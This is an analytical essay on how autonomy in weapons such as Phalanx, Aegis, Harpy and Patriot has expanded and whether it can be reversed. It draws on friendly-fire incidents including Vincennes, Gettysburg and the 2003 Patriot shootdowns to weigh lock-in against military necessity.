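# How incremental expansions of machine autonomy in weapons become hard to reverse

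## What is autonomy in a weapon, and what would it mean to reverse it?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. The US Navy began using the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft approaching a ship, in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Armed forces have continued to automate more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets, usually in small steps.

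*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that without a binding treaty, current patterns in the development and use of these weapons "may become difficult to reverse". More than forty years of cases bear on that concern, but interpreting them requires defining what counts as autonomy and what would count as reversing it.

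### The steps of an attack

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. This definition applies to individual tasks, and an attack consists of several, which soldiers together call the "kill chain". In a simple version, a person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, select it for attack, fire, and then assess whether the shot worked.

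Machines took over these steps at different times. The American air defence network SAGE, which began operating in the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed its operators which defences were in range. The operators then ordered the interception (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War automated a different part of the chain. After the submarine's crew had picked a ship, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The Phalanx automates search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing and the check on whether it has destroyed the target.

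Even a weapon that runs the full sequence leaves people some of the target selection. With the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, people choose the category of target and the machine picks the individual radar. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, people decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then circles, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. A force that wanted to reduce the machine's role in selection could therefore remove signals from the library without changing the rest of the weapon.

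Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and the ICRC refer only to selecting and engaging. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the states at the UN talks agreed to more talks and left open whether any future measures would bind them.

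The definition of autonomy matters most in borderline cases such as landmines. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while others usually leave them out of the discussion because a mine is simple and stays where someone put it. The treaty ban on anti-personnel mines is a large and successful reversal of machine autonomy only if mines count as autonomous weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

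The usual shorthand for the human's role is the "loop". A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack. For example, a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see is in the loop. A computer has found and labelled the aircraft from radar data, and the pilot has no image of it, but the pilot must choose that aircraft or group of aircraft as the target before firing.

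A person is on the loop if they watch and can stop an attack, but the weapon does not need their approval to fire. In its automatic mode, Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence missile, fires on whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene, as when a crew has launched a Harpy.

These labels describe a person's formal position and can overstate their control. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) regard supervised defences as a necessity but concede that a supervisor often has too little time to prevent a wrong shot, though they can prevent the next one. An operator in the loop may also have little influence, since software that proposes targets may, as Sari observes, reduce the operator's role to confirming them. Much of the dispute over "meaningful human control", the contested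 standard that people must understand, judge and be able to stop an attack, is about this gap between a person's formal position and the judgement they exercise.

The line between the categories is blurry too. An American bomb called the CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* extends this reasoning to a hypothetical case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the US definitions whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. A force could give its machines more of the decision in this way without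 changing how it classifies them.

### Several directions of growth

An expansion of autonomy here means any step that gives the machine more of the decision, more kinds of target, or a larger area or more time to operate in. The distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop covers only the first of these.

The list omits a machine's complexity, which Scharre and Horowitz separate from its relationship to the person in charge. The distinction holds up well. A landmine is a simple device that operates with nobody in the loop. A sophisticated image-recognition system may only help a missile hit the tank that its operator chose. Better computers make expansions of autonomy possible, but buying them does not in itself expand autonomy.

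Moving from missiles to vehicles as targets, and from vehicles to people, is an expansion of autonomy even if the weapon's software and the operator's console stay the same. An incoming missile is always a military object, but whether a truck is one depends on who is using it and for what. A person's status can change in the moments before a strike, because people surrender or are wounded. The ICRC finds that today's autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent, and it sees those limits loosening.

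Two weapons that home in on radars show the difference that area and duration make. The HARM, an American missile, has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for around four and a half minutes. It is useless unless the pilot already knows of a radar to fire it at. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres, a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour and at least 2.7 hours of flight, so its crew can launch it with no particular radar in mind. Scharre and Horowitz, who work through these figures, point out that a weapon like the Harpy need not have a more advanced sensor than one like the HARM. The choice of target moved from the person to the machine mostly because the Harpy flies longer and more slowly.

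Autonomous weapons also differ in whether they are used for defence or attack. When Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed the field in 2017, nearly all the weapons that could find and engage targets by themselves were defensive and had human supervisors. The exception was the loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target. Examples include the Harpy and the newer V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can do everything from finding a target to attacking it without an operator. The crew of a defensive gun sits beside it and can cut the power, but a drone in flight has no crew beside it to do this.

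These lines move independently. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, had nobody in or on the loop once the crew had laid it. Anchored to the sea floor, it ignored surface ships, listened for Soviet submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one. Work rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, which makes sense given his description, since every line except the human's role was about as tight as it could be. The GGE's draft asks states to restrict an autonomous weapon's target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, which are nearly the same lines along which autonomy expands.

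### Four depths of rollback

A rollback is a later decision to return some of the machine's role to people. Operators of Patriot and Aegis, the air defence system on US warships, can quickly switch to human control, for instance when friendly aircraft are nearby, but this is not a rollback because the weapons were designed to be used that way. Deciding not to field a weapon isn't a rollback either, because the force has not yet handed any of its role to the machine. For example, the Pentagon developed and tested LOCAAS, a small munition that searched for missile launchers, but never put it into service, which is good evidence of restraint.

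Actual rollbacks come in four depths.

1. Scrapping the weapon. In the 1990s the United States withdrew the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew to where a ship ought to be and, if it found nothing, began a search.
2. Removing the function. The weapon stays, but engineers delete the automatic mode or add a radio link, so that the munition has to ask before it strikes. Work writes that a link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, at the price of extra cost and new weak points for an enemy to attack.
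3. Forbidding its use. The function stays in the machine and an order bars it. Some weapons already live in this condition without ever having left it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target.
4. Moving engagement authority upward. Engagement authority is the right, held at a given level of command, to order a weapon to fire. A battery commander who could once give that order now has to ask a headquarters. Nothing about the machine changes.

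A rollback that changes less is easier to undo. A commander can lift a ban in an afternoon, but a navy that has scrapped a missile needs years and funding to get it back. Retiring a weapon is therefore stronger evidence that autonomy can be reversed than a two-month ban in one war, though even the ban is evidence against the claim that autonomy, once granted, never returns to people.

People who expect rollback to fail point to four obstacles:

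- Precedent: an accepted practice makes a similar later practice easier to justify.
- Doctrine and training: crews who have drilled for years with the automatic mode lose the skill of fighting without it.
- Procurement: contracts, software and staffing plans tie a force to the function it has paid for.
- Rivals' expectations: no force wants to be the one that slowed down while its opponents kept their faster machines.

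### Telling lock-in from usefulness

Lock-in means that a choice persists because leaving it has become difficult or expensive, even if people would now prefer another. A weapon may stay in service for decades because of lock-in or because it works well, and its long service alone doesn't show which. Three questions help to distinguish the two explanations, and all three are needed in every case.

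1. Did anyone with power want to go back?
2. What stopped them?
3. Would the function have survived on its merits anyway?

Someone "with power" means a minister, commander, legislature or procurement office that could have ordered the reversal, not a campaigner or an academic. If no such person ever wanted a reversal, there is no failed attempt to explain. But a "no" is weaker evidence than it seems, because precedent may already have made the practice so ordinary that no officer thinks to question it. The answer to the second question should be a specific obstacle, such as a cancelled budget line or an objection from the users, rather than a general sense of momentum.

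The third question is the most useful for identifying lock-in, as missile defence shows. Scharre and Horowitz argue that crews of these systems face attacks so fast that a person could not physically approve each shot and still defend the ship or base. If they are right, a navy starting from nothing tomorrow, with no existing contracts or habits, would still choose an automatic mode, so the fact that existing navies have kept theirs for forty years is not evidence of lock-in. A slippery-slope argument requires an example of a function that a force keeps even though it would not choose it today.

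The merits of an automatic function can depend on its history. If a navy cuts its crews because the guns can fire themselves, manual operation becomes worse, and an honest assessment will favour keeping the automatic mode. The same happens if a rival builds faster missiles to beat the automatic defence. So the merits that count are those the function would have had if people had not adjusted to it. For some weapons nobody can work that out, and the verdict has to stay open.

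### The weapons that are missing

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, skews the evidence. Weapons that survive leave crews, manuals, foreign customers and accident inquiries for historians to study, while weapons that their owners dropped leave much less. This makes autonomy look harder to reverse than it may have been.

The bias is visible in the best data. Boulanin and Verbruggen's inventory of military research covers projects active or recently completed in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. That scope suits a study of current trends, but it leaves out anything cancelled in the 1980s or 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz do name several abandoned American weapons, including LOCAAS, the anti-ship Tomahawk, torpedo-releasing mines like CAPTOR, and Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar missile that never entered service. Their references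 for LOCAAS and Tacit Rainbow are an online missile directory and a museum fact sheet.

Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who was defending the department's record, treats the end of LOCAAS as proof that the US military will give up a promising weapon when the risk is too high. But he cites both the fear of unintended attacks and the expense of the radio link that would have reduced that risk. It is not obvious from his account whether the Pentagon dropped LOCAAS because it was too autonomous or because making it less autonomous cost too much.

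The evidence on reversals is also incomplete, because rules of engagement, a force's orders on when and how it may use its weapons, are mostly secret. Quietly forbidding an automatic mode leaves no more public trace than quietly permitting it, so outsiders are most likely to miss the two shallowest depths of rollback.

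## Why did ships get automatic defences, and why have they kept them?

Navies automated the last layer of a ship's defence because an anti-ship missile can arrive before the crew has time to react. The danger became obvious on 21 October 1967, when small Egyptian boats at Port Said fired Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat from beyond the range of her guns, sinking her and killing 47 of her crew.

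Computers had already begun to help with air defence, a development Work traces to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and to the later fear of atomic attack from the air, which led to the SAGE network. In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller, related system, the Naval Tactical Data System, to control the air defence of a group of ships. SAGE's operators still ordered each interception, although the network could later send updates directly to the units doing the shooting. After the Eilat was sunk, it was no longer clear that a person could give the order in time.

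### How Phalanx attacks a missile

In January 1973 the US Navy fitted the warship USS Coontz with two 20 mm guns from an Army anti-aircraft vehicle, one aimed by a gunner and the other directed by a fire-control radar. The gunner used a sight and got the range over a telephone. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the Navy judged both guns ineffective and replaced them with missile launchers in about 1977.

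Phalanx, whose design dates from 1969, used a very similar gun but put the radars, computer and gun on a single mount. In 1975 the Navy fired several kinds of missile at a prototype on an empty hulk, and the gun destroyed all of them. It entered service in 1980. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a technical summary by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

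1. A search radar scans for missiles and for fast, low aircraft.
2. The computer works out which objects are threats and ranks them. In automatic mode, the version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six at about 9,100 metres.
3. A second radar tracks the chosen target and aims the gun.
4. The gun fires 50 to 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, so the computer can correct the aim while the gun is firing.
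5. The computer assesses whether the target is destroyed, stops firing and moves on to the next.

The gun can fire without any action by the crew, though they can override it at any point. A full magazine lasts about 20 seconds. Early mounts needed three sailors, and later ones may need only one at a monitoring station, plus two more to reload.

### How an Aegis crew decides in advance

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, connects a warship's radar to all its weapons, including interceptor missiles that reach much further than a gun. Crews control its automation through what the Navy calls "doctrine", if-then statements that they load into the ship's computer. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, lists what a statement can refer to, including an object's range, altitude, course and speed, whether it is in the air or on the water, and how it answers IFF (identification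 friend or foe), a radio query that asks an aircraft to identify itself. A statement might, for example, tell the computer to engage anything that is low, fast and heading for the ship and does not answer IFF.

Scharre (2018) describes the preparation in *Army of None*, having learned about it at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. Months before a deployment, the officers and senior sailors who run Aegis start writing statements based on intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the statements with the firing circuit switched off to check whether local traffic would set off a launch. Only the captain, or the officer on watch with the captain's written authority, can activate a statement.

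Aegis has four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Works out the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | Must still act before a launch |
| Auto-Special | Runs the engagement, including the launch | Watches and can stop it |

Captains can combine them, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which give less warning. They can also group statements so that one button activates them all during a mass attack.

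Another safeguard is a key that physically cuts the power to the launchers. When Scharre watched a simulated engagement in Auto-Special, the officer on watch turned the key on only when the target appeared and turned it off as soon as the missile was away. While the key is on, the computer may fire at anything that fits the active statements, so the person is approving a period of firing rather than each target. Montgomery's argument that the key puts a person back in the loop is therefore only partly right. Approving a period of firing amounts to approving the target when there is only one, as in the demonstration, but not in a mass attack.

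Ships carry Auto-Special but mostly don't use it from day to day. Pete Galluch, the captain who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. Operators Montgomery interviewed distrusted the mode, partly because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements would interact and partly because weather and coastlines can produce false radar contacts.

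Aegis crews reset many of the conditions for meaningful oversight on every deployment, which also makes Aegis a counterexample to the claim in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that those conditions are largely set once a weapon is fielded. Phalanx fits the claim better, since its designers settled most of its logic and its crew mainly chooses when to enable it.

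### The seconds available

The time a crew has depends on when its radar can first detect the missile, and the curve of the earth hides anything low and far away. Allowing for the bending of radar waves, the greatest detection distance in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile 3 metres above the sea, that is about 25.6 kilometres.

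The table shows how long the ship then has before impact, for a missile just below the speed of sound and for one at nearly three times that speed. The Phalanx distances come from NavWeaps.

| Missile's distance from the ship | What happens | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6 km | It comes over the radar horizon | 85 s | 28 s |
| 9.1 km | Phalanx ranks it | 30 s | 10 s |
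| 3.6 km | Phalanx begins its engagement | 12 s | 4 s |
| 1.49 km | It is at the gun's maximum effective range | 5 s | 1.7 s |

The gun's rounds also take time to reach the missile, because they leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second and need at least 1.3 seconds to cover 1.49 kilometres. To hit the slower missile at the edge of the gun's range, the gun therefore has to fire when the missile is about 1.9 kilometres away, some six seconds before it would hit the ship. For the faster missile, the gun has to fire about three seconds before. A person who was already watching the right target and had decided to fire could perhaps press a button in that time, but could not make the decision as well.

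The case is less clear-cut for Aegis. In Scharre's demonstration, a manual launch took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half that time, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. All three are fast enough against one subsonic missile spotted at the horizon. A manual launch may well come too late against a missile travelling at 900 metres a second, because the interceptor also needs time to reach it. Galluch said that manual control works against one or two threats, but a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when cruise missiles come from several directions while the watch is also directing fighters and fighting small boats.

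### Stark and Vincennes

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship never fired a weapon. The formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, found that the Phalanx gun was still in stand-by and that the technician assigned to it had left the control room on personal business. The officer in charge of the control room had assumed the fighter would fly past. According to the chronology in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew had put the gun in stand-by only about a minute before the first hit.

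The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that, under his rules of engagement, he would have been derelict to set it to automatic. The Navy's investigators, however, found that the ship's weapons could have defended her if the crew had used them properly (Los Angeles Times, *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*). These judgements are compatible, because keeping the gun in manual was a reasonable precaution in a busy airway but relied on somebody sitting at the console.

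The United States reacted by revising its rules of engagement to state that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. In September 1987 it also warned aircraft in the Gulf that they could be at risk if they ignored requests to identify themselves. Both changes appear in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which examined the shootdown ten months after that warning.

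On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner and about four minutes after he learned of a possible threat. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, judged that Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

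The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. A sailor had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment kept querying the area around the airfield instead of following the airliner. He announced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had someone check the flight schedule, but the sailor who checked did not find the flight, partly because the control room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the screen in front of him.

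Aegis had recorded the correct altitude throughout. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "performed as designed" and was never meant to identify aircraft types. Its design still contributed to the accident because the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, traces this and other accidents to design decisions made long before the battle. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings.

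Work and Scharre both think that more automation might have saved the airliner. Scharre reasons that well-written doctrine should not make the ship fire at an aircraft on a commercial route that is sending a civilian code. But this depends on what the crew had written. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might send a civilian code as camouflage, or none at all, as Iranian fighters had done that April. A crew worried about that trick could have written a statement that ignored the code, and the computer would then have acted on it faster than Rogers did. Automation would have prevented the crew from misreading the screen, but they could still have written their assumptions about Iranian aircraft into the doctrine.

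Crowe recommended clearer displays. He also considered whether an Aegis cruiser belonged in the Gulf and strongly endorsed keeping one there while Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles remained a threat. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the Army's review of its Patriot accidents, told Scharre that the Navy had spent heavily on learning how to avoid another Vincennes.

### When Phalanx hit its own side

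In the Stark and Vincennes disasters the failures were mostly human. Phalanx has also had accidents of the kind that critics of automatic weapons worry about, in which a crew enables the gun and it fires at something nobody intended:

- In October 1989, during an exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.
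- In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to decoy Iraqi missiles. Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri.
- In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was meant to shoot at a target that an American A-6 was towing, but its Phalanx shot down the aircraft. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators blamed the officer who ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 was out of its reach.

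In each case the gun did roughly what its designers built it to do. The Yūgiri inquiry, like Brindel before it, treated the problem as one of when a person should enable the gun, and both navies kept Phalanx.

### The Red Sea

The fighting with the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, has been the heaviest test of these defences. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to destroy a cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship, roughly five seconds' flight for a subsonic missile.

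Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One destroyed a Super Hornet, whose crew ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind a second jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) recounts the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet and that the strike group's watch officer took almost five minutes to intervene after the first report.

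The crew believed it was shooting at Houthi missiles. The ship's IFF equipment and its data link with the other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down. The cruiser had also restricted its main radar until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

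Investigators still held the captain responsible because he could have known enough not to fire, and the Navy relieved him a month later. As with Vincennes, a person gave the order. But the equipment on Vincennes had the right information and people misread it, while on Gettysburg faulty equipment helped to mislead them. The accident therefore counts against trusting the picture that the machines assemble, even though a person stayed in the loop.

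In response, the Navy spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships. None of the published measures removed an automatic function or required a higher level of command to approve a shot.

### From missiles to boats and bases

Meanwhile Phalanx took on more kinds of target. The 1980 version dealt with low-flying missiles, and the 1988 version added missiles that dive from above. A 1999 version with an infrared camera could also attack small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, including drones. A later upgrade lets a ship's command system control the gun's sensors and modes.

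Firing on boats is a larger step than firing on diving missiles, because boats carry people and may be civilian. The machine's role may not have grown with the target list, however. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as automatically detecting, tracking and engaging missiles and fast aircraft. The Navy claims only an "ability to counter" small craft, helicopters and drones, which is consistent with a sailor choosing each of those targets.

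Phalanx also moved ashore. In 2004 General Peter Schoomaker, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for better protection against rockets and mortars for troops in Iraq, and the first two land-based versions arrived there in May 2005. Separate radars detect an incoming round, strobe lights warn people to take cover, and Phalanx shoots at the round. The target is still always a munition, but the gun now fires over places where people live. To reduce the danger, the Army replaced the solid tungsten rounds with explosive ones that self-destruct.

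*Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes two further offshoots of Phalanx. SeaRAM combines the Phalanx radar with a missile launcher for longer range, and the other uses the Phalanx mount for laser weapons.

### Lock-in or the missile?

This record contains no case of a minister, admiral or legislature trying to remove automatic fire from ships, though secret orders may have banned automatic modes for a time. Captains often left automatic fire off, but that was ordinary use of the weapon rather than a rollback. After Stark, officials said the crew should have used the ship's defences. After Vincennes and Gettysburg, senior officers asked for better displays, software and training.

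Most of the recorded pressure has been for more automation. Montgomery, a serving officer, wanted the Navy to reconsider its reliance on human judgement. She opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles sink a destroyer because the crew has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire. Distrust among the Navy's own operators is one reason the automatic modes have not been used more.

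Nobody with power appears to have tried to reverse automatic fire, so there is no obstacle to identify, and judging this case depends on whether navies would choose it again today. For Phalanx they almost certainly would. Even the slower missile, which is about as fast as the ones that sank the Eilat, leaves the gun only about five seconds, so ships would need automatic fire even if rivals had not since built faster missiles. Smaller crews did not create the need either, since the Navy had tried and rejected a manually aimed gun before Phalanx entered service.

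Navies have also had reasons to drop the Phalanx gun. NavWeaps reports that in the late 1990s Phalanx was available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time, and that critics increasingly thought its rounds too weak for modern missiles. SeaRAM addresses the second complaint by replacing the gun while keeping the radar. A navy that can change the weapon and still chooses fast automatic defence probably values that function, even if contracts and habits also tie it to the manufacturer.

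The case for Auto-Special depends more on circumstances. A ship that expected one subsonic missile at a time could do without the mode, which is needed only against very fast missiles or large attacks. Governments can reduce that need by keeping ships out of range, but Crowe decided against doing so in 1988, and the United States sent its ships into the Red Sea in 2023. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that forces intend to let such weapons fire by themselves only when people lack the time to respond. Given those decisions, this is also a fair account of why ships have kept the mode.

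Speed does not justify automatic fire against everything Phalanx can now hit. A boat travelling at 40 knots needs about 72 seconds to cross the gun's effective range, which is enough time for a sailor to look at it through the camera and decide. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defences have made a reduced human role seem normal. If a navy ever let Phalanx choose which boats to fire at, the boats' speed could not justify the change, and precedent would be a more likely explanation.

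## What happened when Patriot's automatic mode was restricted?

No admiral or minister seems to have tried to remove automatic fire from warships, but the US military restricted it on the Army's Patriot three times, first when the weapon entered service in 1984 and then twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These restrictions are unusually well documented because two governments investigated after three aircrew died in 2003, and a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s wrote about what he had seen.

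### A mode borrowed from another weapon

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects and helps prepare the shot, but an operator must authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, regards semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on Hawk, the Army's previous missile, and automatic mode as a much larger one.

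The leap was possible because the firing logic already existed. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that it came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer largely ran the battle by itself. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a missed warhead would do far more harm than a wrong shot. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where the computer is more likely to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gives operators few ways to influence an engagement in progress, whereas an Aegis captain can set firing conditions in advance and use different modes for different threats.

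Some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. Hawley worked on studies that found its logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot reached its units in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use the mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was already there and might prove useful in a Cold War emergency. Crews had never had automatic fire, so the instruction wasn't a rollback. The instruction was easy to abandon because crews could start using the mode without new equipment.

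### From forbidden to normal

The Army built Patriot to shoot at aircraft. Upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it in automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because, in Hawley's judgement, the steps of such an engagement are too many and too quick for a person to approve each one. The 1984 instruction was thus not followed in combat against a kind of target that the early studies had not been about.

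The number of Scuds the missiles hit is disputed. Theodore Postol, a critic of the system, told Congress in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to a high miss rate. The Army still came home proud of Patriot, and Hawley thinks this pride turned into complacency. He heard of several times when the automatic mode had nearly led to an attack on friendly aircraft, but none had ended in a loss. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated systems and urged the people who developed Patriot's software and training to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

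The Army then cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training did not warn them about it. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied".

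That loss of skill is one reason some people expect rollback to fail. The Army could have gone back to semi-automatic mode on any day between 1991 and 2003, but by the end it would have been handing the decision to crews with little practice making it.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. Some sources give the date as 22 March because it was not yet midnight GMT.

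*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the profile that Patriot's computer used for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

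The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not have shown. It also found faults on the American side:

- The computer's profile covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when a narrower one based on Iraq's would have been safer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
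- Nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Training had taught the crew to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley's 2007 study puts the time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure looks more reliable because investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. A minute would have been long enough for a sceptical crew to decide to hold fire.

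This launch may not have been automatic. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which would fit semi-automatic mode, while Hawley treats both 2003 accidents as products of the automatic mode. The inquiry also blames "autonomous" operation, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. It also found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

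### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer remained in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Hawley reconstructs what happened on the ground:

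1. Electromagnetic interference made Patriot's radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted them to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
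4. The interceptor flew towards the false track and switched on its own seeker. It found White's aircraft and killed him.

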